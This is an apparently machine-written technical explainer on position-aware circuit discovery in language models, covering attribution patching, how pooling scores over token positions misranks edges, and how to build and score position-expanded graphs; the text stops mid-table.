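# Position-aware circuit discovery in language models

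## What a circuit is, and how automated search came to ignore token positions

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what neural networks do by taking apart their internal computation. One of its basic objects is the circuit, a small part of a language model's computation that suffices for one task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink. Researchers traced the first circuits in language models by hand and noted at which word of the prompt each part did its work. From 2023 on, they automated much of the search, but most of the programs ignored position and included a part either everywhere in the prompt or nowhere. Position-aware circuit discovery is also automated, but it identifies the positions where each part belongs to the circuit.

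### The model as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers favour because it is small, splits the year "1741" into "17" and "41". A token's position is its place in the prompt, counted from the left. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, including the comma, and "John" is at positions 4 and 10.

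The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for every position. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for the position, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. An attention head carries information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position it computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head at position $t$ compares its query with the keys at all positions up to $t$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

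$$z_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} a_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}, \qquad a_{t,\cdot} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots, \frac{q_t \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. The weights $a_{t,t'}$ are the head's attention pattern. Researchers say a head "attends" from one token to another when the weight between them is large.

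Because every component adds its output to the same stream, each component's input is the sum of all earlier components' outputs. The model can therefore be drawn naturally as a graph. The nodes are the components (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small), and an edge runs from each component to every later one that receives its output. Many researchers also split a head's input into separate edges for query, key and value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the graph in which GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges. It is a good circuit if the model still does the task when everything outside the subset carries no information about the task.

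### Two tasks

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task on which researchers have since tried most search methods. Each prompt names two people and then names one of them again as the giver of something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next token should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

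Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The Greater-Than task comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any two-digit continuation above 41 is correct. Because there are many correct answers, Hanna and colleagues did not use a difference between two logits. They took the total probability of all end years above the start year and subtracted the total probability of the rest. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on average, where 100% would mean that it put all its probability on correct years. They excluded years that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, so the last two digits of the start year are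 always a separate token.

Each of these clean prompts has a counterfactual partner that keeps the sentence structure but removes the information that determines the answer. For IOI, the partner uses three unrelated names, as in "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". For Greater-Than, the start year becomes 1701. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 41 will then raise the probability of years above 01, which is wrong for the original sentence.

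The choice of partner prompt also determines what a search can find. Both IOI prompts call for a name, so whatever makes the model predict a name works the same way in both, and comparing them will not reveal it.

### Patching, and a cheap estimate of it

Researchers use activation patching to test whether an edge matters. They run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save its activations, then run it on the clean prompt and replace that one edge's value with the saved one. The receiving component gets the counterfactual version of one sender's output and the clean version of everything else. If the logit difference falls sharply, the edge was carrying information needed for the task.

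It is one form of ablation, which means replacing an activation with a value that lacks the task information. Other researchers replace the activation with zeros or with an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three random names. Because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, they averaged only over prompts from the same template.

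Patching is exact, but it needs a separate run of the model for every edge, on every prompt. With 32,923 edges and a few hundred prompts that already means millions of runs, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the runs with an estimate from calculus. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$ the attribution score

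$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^{*} - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{v} M(x)$$

where $z_u$ is the sender's output on the clean prompt, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $\nabla_v M(x)$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input on the clean run. In words: take how much the sender's output would change, and multiply by how sensitive the final answer is to a change arriving at the receiver.

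Suppose the vectors had only two entries. A head writes $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ on the clean prompt and $(0.2,\ 0.9)$ on the counterfactual one, a change of $(-0.8,\ 0.4)$. The gradient at the input of a later head is $(2.0,\ -1.0)$, so the score of that edge is $-0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.4 \times (-1.0) = -2.0$. If the clean logit difference was 3.5, EAP predicts that patching the edge would reduce it to 1.5. The gradient at the input of a late MLP block is $(0.1,\ 0.3)$, so the edge from the same sender to that block scores $-0.08 + 0.12 = 0.04$. The search would keep the first edge and probably drop the second.

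EAP saves computation because all edges out of a sender share the first factor, the sender's change, and all edges into a receiver share the second, the gradient. The gradient can be shared because the receiver's input is a plain sum, so a small change has the same effect whichever sender it came from. For each prompt pair, two forward passes give every sender's change and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each score is then a dot product. EAP averages the absolute values of the scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges and keeps the top ones.

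The estimate is rough. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with true patching on a task about Python docstrings and found a weak fit ($R^2 = 0.27$), with EAP tending to overstate effects. EAP also fails where the gradient is zero, which rules out some metrics. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) described two ways attribution patching can miss important components. A common fix, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several steps between the counterfactual and the clean input instead of using only the gradient at one end. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared search methods across four tasks and five models. EAP-IG did best on average, and plain EAP was not far behind.

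### Circuits made by hand named their tokens

The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. They counted a head as part of the circuit at a particular token, so they gave the circuit's size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit involves five tokens. IO is the indirect object ("Mary"), S1 and S2 are the first and second mention of the subject ("John"), S1+1 is the token right after S1 ("went"), and End is the last token ("to").

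| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | S1+1 | S1 | record which name came just before |
| Duplicate Token Heads | S2 | S1 | signal that this name is a repeat |
| Induction Heads | S2 | S1+1 | give a similar signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | End | S2 | turn the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover Heads | End | IO | copy the remaining name into the prediction |

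Two more groups of heads write at End. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when researchers disable the regular Name Mover Heads.

Without the positions, the table would explain little, because the mechanism passes information from S1 to S2 to End and the heads make sense as steps along that path.

Hanna and colleagues described Greater-Than in similar terms. They found that MLP blocks 8 to 11 make the comparison at the last token. These blocks can't read the start year directly, so a handful of heads in the middle layers bring the "41" there by attending from the last token to the start year's final two digits.

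The most instructive case for positions is a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) found in a toy model with attention heads but no MLP blocks, described in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. The prompt is a Python function whose documentation lists the function's arguments one per line, and the model has to name the next one. If the relevant arguments are A, B and C, and the documentation has covered A and B, the model should name C.

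Heimersheim and Janiak patched every head at every position and traced the information from token to token. In layer 1, head 1.4 (the fifth head of that layer, since numbering starts at zero) copies the identity of B from its place in the function definition onto the comma after it. In layer 2, head 2.0 carries it on to C. At the end of the prompt, head 1.4 instead looks up the argument that the documentation mentioned last, which is also B. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 then use the match between the two copies of B to pick out C.

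So head 1.4 appears twice in the circuit, with a different role each time. Heimersheim and Janiak checked this on short artificial prompts and found that its attention pattern changes with the token it acts on. After a comma, it attends to the last few tokens, and after the word that opens each documentation line, it attends to whatever followed that word earlier.

These researchers alternated between two kinds of evidence to decide whether a head at one token takes its information from another. Patching showed that a head mattered at a given position, and the attention pattern showed where it was reading from. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found the S-Inhibition Heads by patching the inputs to the queries of the Name Mover Heads at End. They then saw that the S-Inhibition Heads put an average attention weight of 0.51 on S2, so they continued the search there.

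*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to drawing links this way. The method does not scale, since somebody has to look at the patterns. It leaves room for human bias about which links seem sensible. And a large attention weight may not indicate a causal effect on the answer.

The last objection seems the most serious. An attention weight measures how much of a value vector a head takes in, but not whether that vector holds anything the task needs. It also doesn't distinguish the ways an earlier token can matter. In the Greater-Than circuit, feeding the heads counterfactual values destroyed the behaviour, while feeding them counterfactual queries and keys reduced performance by about 15%. The attention pattern alone would not have revealed that difference. The hand-made circuits are better supported than this might suggest,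 because the researchers who built them also tested the finished circuits. The Greater-Than circuit kept 89.5% of the model's score and the IOI circuit kept 87%. But those tests evaluated each circuit as a whole, so individual links could still be wrong.

### How the positions went missing

Conmy and colleagues described circuit research as three steps: choose a task and a metric, choose how finely to divide the model, and patch until only the necessary edges remain. They listed whether to split components by token position among the choices in the second step. Their program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automated the tedious third step. It works backwards from the output, and at each node it removes one incoming edge at a time by setting it to its counterfactual value, then measures how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge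 out permanently. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the manual work had also found.

In nearly all of these experiments, ACDC treated each edge as a single item regardless of prompt length, either keeping it at every token or removing it at every token. The result is a position-pooled circuit. In a position-specific circuit, the same edge can be kept at one token and removed at another.

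Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that on the docstring task their program found head 1.4 but could not show that it has two functions. They had left positions out "for performance reasons", since the long prompts would have made the runs much slower, but they noted that the method does not require leaving them out. ACDC needs a run for every edge it considers, and a separate copy of each edge at each of the 14 tokens of the example sentence would increase the number of edges from 32,923 to about 461,000.

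They also showed that a circuit search could distinguish token positions. For prompts such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", where the model should continue with "she", they gave the graph separate nodes at five chosen tokens and grouped the other positions together. MLP block 7 at the word "is" had more incoming edges than any other node. That is an odd place for gender information to collect, and a search that pooled all positions could not have located it. The experiment worked because every prompt followed one template, so "is" was always in the same position.

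With EAP the excuse of cost largely disappears. The sender's change and the receiver's gradient are both available at every token, so EAP computes a separate product for each position whether anyone wants it or not. Then it adds them up:

$$g(u \to v) = \sum_{t} (z_{u,t}^{*} - z_{u,t})^{\top}\, \nabla_{v,t} M(x)$$

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applied EAP to a different kind of language model, spells the step out: sum over the sequence and over the entries of the vectors, then average over the prompts. The position-level numbers exist for a moment and are gone. (They cover only edges within one position. Links between positions need extra work.)

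Summing over positions makes it easy to average over a dataset, because every prompt then yields the same list of edges, whatever its length. If positions are kept, someone must first decide which token in one prompt corresponds to which token in the next. But the sum can rank edges wrongly, for instance when an edge helps at one token and hurts at another.

The way researchers evaluated automated search probably also encouraged them to ignore token positions. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC by how well it recovered known circuits, and for this test they rewrote the IOI circuit as 1,041 edges between heads and MLP blocks, with no token roles. Syed and colleagues also used the earlier hand-made circuits as ground truth. A program that got the positions right would not have scored any higher on such a test. Later definitions also left out positions. For Mueller and colleagues, a node is typically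 something like "attention head 10 at layer 12".

Some work did distinguish between token positions. Kramár and colleagues scored components separately at each position but, as Haklay and colleagues point out, did not build circuits from the scores.

Pooling is still common in 2026. The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains ACDC to newcomers with a graph of heads and MLP layers and does not mention positions among its nodes. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used EAP-IG to study how adding a fixed vector to a model's activations makes it refuse requests or stop refusing them. They worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters, took a dot product at each token and summed over tokens, as in 2023. About a tenth of the edges were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Their texts were free-form requests and answers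 of different lengths without a shared template, so they had no common positions such as S2 or End by which to group the scores.

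## How pooling over positions misranks edges, and how to check for it

Haklay and colleagues describe two ways in which EAP's sum over tokens can put edges in the wrong order: cancellation and overestimation.

### Cancellation and overestimation

Summing an edge's scores over positions can hide its importance, because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, an edge that scores +100 at the first of three tokens, −95 at the second and 0 at the third has a sum of 5. Another edge that scores 10 at every token has a sum of 30, so a search that ranks edges by the absolute value of the sum puts it well ahead, although its highest score is a tenth of the other edge's. Since a score predicts how the metric would change after ablation, the edge with mixed signs lowers the right answer's lead at the first token and raises it at the second. A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs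 both effects, but a pooled search will probably drop both. Cancellation therefore leads to low recall, meaning that the search misses edges that matter.

Pooling can also overestimate an edge. In a four-token prompt, an edge that scores 20 at every token sums to 80 and outranks an edge that scores 50 at one token and 0 at the rest. The first edge does have the larger total, but a position-specific circuit could gain 50 by keeping the second edge at one token, while the first adds only 20 per token. Small scores are also where a rough gradient estimate is least reliable. If the estimate for an edge with no effect is off by 2 in the same direction at every token, the edge scores 100 over a 50-token prompt and enters the circuit. This lowers precision, the share of the circuit's edges that matter. Precision suffers even when the ranking is right, because a pooled circuit that includes the edge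 scoring 50 also keeps it at the three tokens where it scored 0.

Both sums are calculated correctly. To a first approximation, 5 is the correct estimate of the effect of ablating the mixed edge at all three tokens at once. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists token positions as one of six choices that together define an ablation. A pooled score fits an ablation at all tokens, but it is misleading as a measure of the edge's importance at a particular token. It may also stop being accurate as the search removes other edges, because the +100 and the −95 may no longer offset each other once most of the model's connections are ablated.

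### How far the rankings differ on a real task

Haklay and colleagues measured the two effects on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the same edges under different rules. Write $g_{x,t}(e)$ for the score of edge $e$ at token $t$ of prompt $x$. The rules are

$$A(e)=\sum_x\sum_t |g_{x,t}(e)|,\qquad S(e)=\sum_x\Big|\sum_t g_{x,t}(e)\Big|,\qquad X(e)=\sum_x\max_t |g_{x,t}(e)|$$

$S$, the signed sum, is the usual EAP rule. $A$, the absolute sum, removes the signs before adding, so nothing can cancel. $X$ takes only the largest score in each prompt. Applied to the four edges above, on a single prompt, they give:

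| Scores by token | Absolute sum $A$ | Signed sum $S$ | Maximum $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100, −95, 0 | 195 | 5 | 100 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

$A$ and $S$ differ only for edges with mixed signs, so comparing them isolates cancellation. Haklay and colleagues measure overestimation by comparing $A$ with $X$, which shows how much an edge gains from being spread over many tokens. For each pair of rules, they took the top 1%, 5% and 10% of edges and measured what share of one list was missing from the other. As a control, they applied a single rule to three subsets of the data and compared the resulting lists.

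| Edges compared | Lists differ by (control) | Rank correlation (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, top 1% | 17.1% (3.9%) | 0.760 (0.985) |
| Cancellation, top 5% | 13.4% (2.4%) | 0.831 (0.991) |
| Cancellation, top 10% | 12.1% (2.3%) | 0.877 (0.992) |
| Overestimation, top 1% | 17.5% (3.6%) | 0.772 (0.984) |
| Overestimation, top 5% | 14.6% (2.1%) | 0.811 (0.993) |
| Overestimation, top 10% | 12.4% (2.2%) | 0.864 (0.993) |

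In a graph of about 33,000 edges, the top 1% is about 330 edges. Switching between $A$ and $S$ replaces about 56 of them, while switching to other prompts replaces about 13. The disagreement is largest at the top of the list, which is a problem because small circuits are built from those edges.

This is good evidence that the choice of rule matters on IOI, but weaker evidence about which edges belong in the circuit, since Haklay and colleagues did not patch the disputed edges to see which list was right. The maximum is also a questionable standard, because it gives an edge no extra credit for contributing at several tokens. More than 80% of the top edges were the same under either rule, so it isn't surprising that pooled searches have found usable circuits.

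Scores can also change sign from one prompt to the next. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an overview of a competition in locating circuits, describes an entry by Nikankin and colleagues, who resampled the prompts many times and discarded edges whose EAP-IG score did not keep a consistent sign. This is a sensible way to filter noise, but if applied after pooling, it could also remove edges whose scores cancel across positions. For example, an edge that scores +100 and −95 at two positions on one prompt, and +95 and −100 at the same positions on the next, has pooled scores of 5 and −5. The pooled score changes sign even though the edge does nearly the same thing on both prompts.

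### The carry in addition

A better ranking rule would not be enough for some mechanisms, such as carrying in addition, because describing them requires positions. In 347 + 285, the ones digits make 12, so a 1 goes to the tens. The tens then make 13, so a 1 goes to the hundreds, and the answer is 632. A carry never goes straight from the ones to the hundreds. If every digit is a token, a position-specific circuit can include the links from ones to tens and from tens to hundreds, and leave out the link from ones to hundreds. A pooled circuit has a single edge for all three, so it cannot distinguish correct addition from a procedure that sends carries to the wrong column.

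Trained models do not quite follow the school method, but they depend on position just as much. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers on sums and differences, with each digit as its own token. These models write the leading digit of the answer first, so in 555 + 448 = 1003 they must compute the carry all the way from the rightmost digits before writing anything. The models that add accurately sort each pair of digits into one of three classes. Pairs that sum to 8 or less produce no carry, pairs that sum to 10 or more produce one, and pairs that sum to 9 produce one only if a carry arrives from the right. The models then combine the classes to resolve the pairs that sum to 9.

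Quirke and colleagues name every node by its token position as well as its layer and head, because the same head can do different things at different tokens. In their map of a six-digit model, one head in the first layer classifies the hundreds pair at one token, the thousands pair at the next, the tens pair at the equals sign and the ten-thousands pair at the token after that. Another head in the same layer also classifies carries before the answer begins, then switches to adding digits without their carries. A pooled circuit would include both heads but not show how their roles change between tokens.

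Pooling over positions would reveal very little about these models. A five-digit model has eight components and 19 tokens, so it has 152 component-token pairs. When Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of these pairs and replaced the others with their average activations, the model retained 94% of its accuracy on addition. In a harsher test, which used activations from other prompts instead, it retained 62%. With 48 random pairs, it retained none. But in their map of one five-digit model, seven of the eight components are used at some token, so a pooled list of components would include almost the whole model.

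The relevant token may be a space rather than a digit. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each output digit represents the incoming carry at that space.

Digit and token positions do not always match, however. In Llama 3 8B, "347" is one token, but Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of MLP neurons for ones, tens and hundreds in this model. When they replaced the ones group's activations on 347 + 231 with those from 261 + 512, only the last digit of the answer changed, from 578 to 573. Their main experiments avoided carries, but the difficulty applies whenever one token holds a whole number. Keeping token positions apart will not separate the digits in that case, so a search would have to divide the MLP blocks more finely.

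### Different position profiles are not yet different mechanisms

Scores kept separate by position are easy to overinterpret. An edge may have most of its score at one token for some prompts and at another token for others, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to conclude from this that the model handles the two kinds of prompt differently.

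Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, then a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band in the training data, so the words can be common or rare while the task stays the same. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. With three independent draws of prompts for each condition, this gave 75 position-pooled circuits.

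Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for different bands differed in structure but mostly not in function. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. But when the researchers tested the circuits on each other's prompts, edges that appeared for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges common to at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits. ACDC seems to have been choosing among interchangeable routes. The researchers call this "phantom specialization", and they found broadly the same pattern on a second task, subject-verb agreement.

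A transfer test is informative only if it can fail, so they also built a case where it should. They trained small transformers to either copy an earlier word or answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other.

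Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that pooling over positions could inflate their transfer results. If common words use an edge at one token and rare words use it at another, a pooled circuit keeps the edge at both tokens and works for both kinds of word. In the same study, the shared core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when they kept extra edges in a different way, by including all outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the core. Nobody has measured how much pooling over positions raises accuracy on this task.

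To check where the scores fall, they recomputed EAP-IG with a separate score for each edge at each token. They found 64 to 74% of the total absolute score at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The 17 positions before the repeated words scored exactly zero because the counterfactual replaces only the repeated words. The two prompts are identical up to that point, so no sender's output changes, and the scores are zero whatever the gradient. The target word, which the model has to copy, is at one of those 17 positions, and later tokens still read it through attention.

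For edges that two circuits shared, they then compared how the score was spread over the five remaining tokens. The spread was nearly the same everywhere, with a cosine similarity of 0.981 to 0.995 within a band and 0.978 to 0.990 between bands (1 would mean identical profiles). The difference amounts to one or two percent of the score moving to another token. It is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0011), but they decline to call it functional specialisation.

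That seems right, because a profile shows how a gradient estimate is distributed across tokens, not whether the model would fail if the edge were missing at one of them. The same study had already found that whole edges could differ between bands with almost no effect on what the circuits could do, so a small shift within shared edges is even weaker evidence.

A transfer test with position-specific circuits would be more informative. One would build a circuit for rare words, keeping each edge only at its selected tokens, and run it on common words. If common words need an edge at a token where the rare-word circuit lacks it, accuracy should fall further than it does on a new sample of rare words. Without the comparison to new rare words, ordinary variation between searches could be mistaken for a difference in mechanism.

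### A check before the full search

A position-specific search needs a larger graph and a way to align prompts, but a researcher can check beforehand whether pooling is likely to distort the ranking. The rules $A$, $S$ and $X$ all reduce each prompt to one number per edge before combining prompts, so the prompts can differ in length and don't need to share a template.

Scoring each position separately takes only a small change to an ordinary EAP program. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the scoring of components as a single line of code, and the change is to leave out that line's sum over positions. For the 14-token IOI sentence, the separate edge scores take up about 2 megabytes, and the program can discard them after updating the three totals. Two quick tests catch most coding mistakes. The separate scores should add up to the old pooled ones, and they should be zero at every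 token before the clean and counterfactual prompts first differ.

The next step is to rank the edges under each rule and compare the top of each list, cut off at the size of the circuit one hopes to find. As a control, one can split the prompts into three parts and compare the lists that a single rule gives on each part. On IOI, the lists differed four to seven times as much between rules as between parts. There is no agreed threshold for this ratio, but a value close to one would mean that pooling changes the order no more than a new sample of prompts does.

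It also helps to compute how much of the total score cancels:

$$1-\frac{\sum_x\sum_e\big|\sum_t g_{x,t}(e)\big|}{\sum_x\sum_e\sum_t |g_{x,t}(e)|}$$

Bayat Makou and colleagues found 7 to 13% on the copying task. An average over all edges can hide heavy cancellation in a few of them, so the edges with the largest absolute sums are worth checking separately. For a single edge, if one token accounts for a share $s > 1/2$ of the absolute score, the signed sum keeps at least $2s-1$ of that score. An edge with 90% of its absolute score at one token therefore loses at most 20% of it. The edge with +100 and −95 has 51% at one token and keeps less than 3%.

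The final check is to patch some of the edges whose ranks differ most between the rules, once at each edge's highest-scoring token and once at all tokens. For 20 edges and 50 prompts this takes 2,000 patched runs, far fewer than patching every edge would take. The check is useful because all three rankings rely on the same rough gradient estimate and can be wrong in the same way.

The check does not cover links between positions, because EAP does not score them. Similar rankings also do not guarantee circuits of similar size. An edge that matters only at the last token gets the same score under all three rules, but a pooled circuit still keeps it at every token.

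Pooling loses the least information when one token accounts for nearly all of the score, as can happen when the counterfactual changes only the end of the prompt. It is riskier when information passes through several tokens before reaching the answer, as in IOI, or when one head performs two functions, as in the docstring circuit. Someone who only wants to know which heads take part can often pool, but should rank edges by the sum of their absolute scores. This takes no extra compute and prevents cancellation, although it still favours edges with small scores at many tokens.

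## Building the graph with positions and scoring its edges

EAP scores every edge at every token with almost no extra computation, but it doesn't score the links through which an attention head moves information from one token to another. The IOI circuit is hard to understand without these links, since they make up its path from S1 to S2 to End. Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), Haklay and colleagues' method, adds them to the graph and estimates the effect of each one.

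### A copy of every component at every token

The position-expanded graph has a separate node for each component at each token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, an embedding (the residual stream's starting vector) and the output logits. That makes 158 nodes per token, or 1,896 for a 12-token prompt.

Ordinary edges connect components at the same token, as in the pooled graph. Each sender has three edges to a receiving head, one each for the query, key and value. Cross-position edges connect copies of the same head. The head at position $t$ has a query edge, a key edge and a value edge for every position $t' \le t$. No cross-position edge connects a head to a different head or to an MLP block, because only attention moves information between tokens, and it does so within a single head.

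In Greater-Than, the "41" of 1741 is token 8 and the model answers at token 12. One path through the graph starts at the embedding of token 8 and enters the value input of a head at token 8. It then follows a value edge to the same head at token 12, passes through an MLP block there, and ends at the logits. The head's copy at token 8 is on this path only because the model computes the value there, so what that copy attends to doesn't affect the path.

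Each query edge represents one comparison between the query at the later token, $t$, and the key at $t'$. Because the query belongs to the later token, nothing travels from $t'$ to $t$ along this edge.

### Counting the edges

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* counts 32,491 edges in the pooled graph of GPT-2 small, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out by type of receiver. A head in layer $l$, counting from zero, can receive the embedding plus 12 heads and one MLP block from each earlier layer, or $1+13l$ outputs. With 12 heads per layer and three inputs per head, that gives 31,320 edges. An MLP block also receives the 12 heads of its own layer, which adds 1,014 edges in total, and the output receives everything, which adds 157:

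$$36\sum_{l=0}^{11}(1+13l)\;+\;\sum_{l=0}^{11}(13+13l)\;+\;157\;=\;31{,}320+1{,}014+157\;=\;32{,}491$$

Twelve tokens need 12 copies of these ordinary edges, or 389,892. Twelve tokens also form 78 pairs in which $t'$ is no later than $t$, and each of the 144 heads has three edges per pair, so there are $144\times 3\times 78=33{,}696$ cross-position edges. The whole graph has 423,588 edges. For a prompt of $T$ tokens the count is

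$$E(T)=32{,}491\,T+432\cdot\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The graph for a one-token prompt would have 32,923 edges, the same number Conmy and colleagues reported for their pooled graph. The two published counts of the pooled graph differ by 432 edges, or three per head.

The formula fits the averages that Haklay and colleagues report. Their IOI prompts in which the indirect object comes first average 593,474 edges in GPT-2 small, or about 16.4 tokens. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the same reasoning gives 1,592,881 ordinary edges per token, and their average of 25.7 million edges corresponds to about 16 tokens. The Llama-3-8B figures fit only if every head is counted as having its own keys and values. But groups of four heads share them in this model, and a count based on the shared keys and values would be about half as large.

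The entry for Greater-Than is misprinted as "423,59.0" in both the preprint and the conference version. The calculation above suggests that the intended figure was about 423,590. At one point Haklay and colleagues write that heads connect to heads at "subsequent" positions, which would exclude the link from a token to itself and give 418,404 edges. But their equations include that link, and the printed digits indicate that their count does too.

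Only the cross-position part grows with the square of the prompt length:

| Tokens | Ordinary edges | Cross-position edges | Cross-position share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 389,892 | 33,696 | 8% |
| 50 | 1,624,550 | 550,800 | 25% |
| 150 | 4,873,650 | 4,892,400 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 32,491,000 | 216,216,000 | 87% |

The number of ordinary edges per token grows roughly with the square of the number of components, while the number of cross-position edges per pair of tokens grows only with the number of heads. In Llama-3-8B, the two kinds of edges become equal in number only at about 1,040 tokens. For short prompts, most of the increase in size therefore comes from copying the original graph for each token, and cross-position edges add little.

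Many edges in the expanded graph must score zero. If the metric depends only on the prediction at the last token, the logits at the other 11 tokens have no effect on it. Neither do the outputs of the last layer's heads and MLP at those tokens, since they affect only those logits. This rules out 24,827 of the 423,588 edges, or 6%. The choice of counterfactual rules out many more. The two Greater-Than prompts are identical up to token 7, so the 227,437 ordinary edges at those tokens, more than half of the graph, score zero.

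### Why EAP's formula fails between tokens

EAP's formula is valid only when the sender's output is one of the terms summed to form the receiver's input, because a change in the sender then reaches the receiver unaltered. This condition holds between components at the same token because they all read from the same residual stream.

Multiplying the change in a vector at token 8 by the gradient at token 12 does not correctly score an edge between them, because it skips the attention computation. The vector never enters the residual stream at token 12 directly. A head at token 12 reads a value computed from it, scales that value by an attention weight and maps the result back with $W_O$. If the vector affects the head's key instead, it changes the attention weights and therefore how much the head takes from each token. The product would be the same for a head that puts 90% of its attention on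 token 8 and for a head that ignores token 8.

Backpropagation gives a gradient for the key and the value at token 8. But each gradient adds up the effects through all later tokens that attend to token 8, so it cannot show which of those tokens matter.

### Recomputing the head's output

PEAP splits the problem at the head's output. It first works out exactly how one replacement would change the output at the later token, and then uses the gradient to estimate what that change would do to the metric. In matrix form, the head's output at position $t$ is

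$$z_t=W_O\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_tK_t^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_t\right)$$

where $K_t$ and $V_t$ hold the keys and values of positions 1 to $t$. The score of a cross-position edge is

$$g=(z_t^{*}-z_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_t}M(x)$$

where $z_t^{*}$ is the output after the replacement. It has one form for each type of edge:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{value:}\quad z_t^{*}&=W_O\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_tK_t^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[v_1,\dots,v_{t'}^{*},\dots,v_t]\right)\\[4pt]
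\text{key:}\quad z_t^{*}&=W_O\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t[k_1,\dots,k_{t'}^{*},\dots,k_t]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_t\right)\\[4pt]
\text{query:}\quad z_t^{*}&=W_O\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[q_tk_1^{\top},\dots,q_t^{*}k_{t'}^{\top},\dots,q_tk_t^{\top}]}{\sqrt d}\right)V_t\right)
\end{aligned}$$

A star marks the replacement value, taken from the counterfactual prompt or, under mean ablation, from an average over prompts. Terms without a star keep their clean values.

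In a small example, a single head at position 3 has attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three tokens, after division by $\sqrt d$. The values are the scalars 3, 0 and 1, and $W_O$ and the gradient are both 1. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the output is $0.665\times3+0.090\times1=2.09$. The counterfactual value at token 1 is 0, the counterfactual key lowers the first score to 0, and the counterfactual query lowers it to −1.

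| Replacement | Scores | Weights | Values | Output | Edge score |
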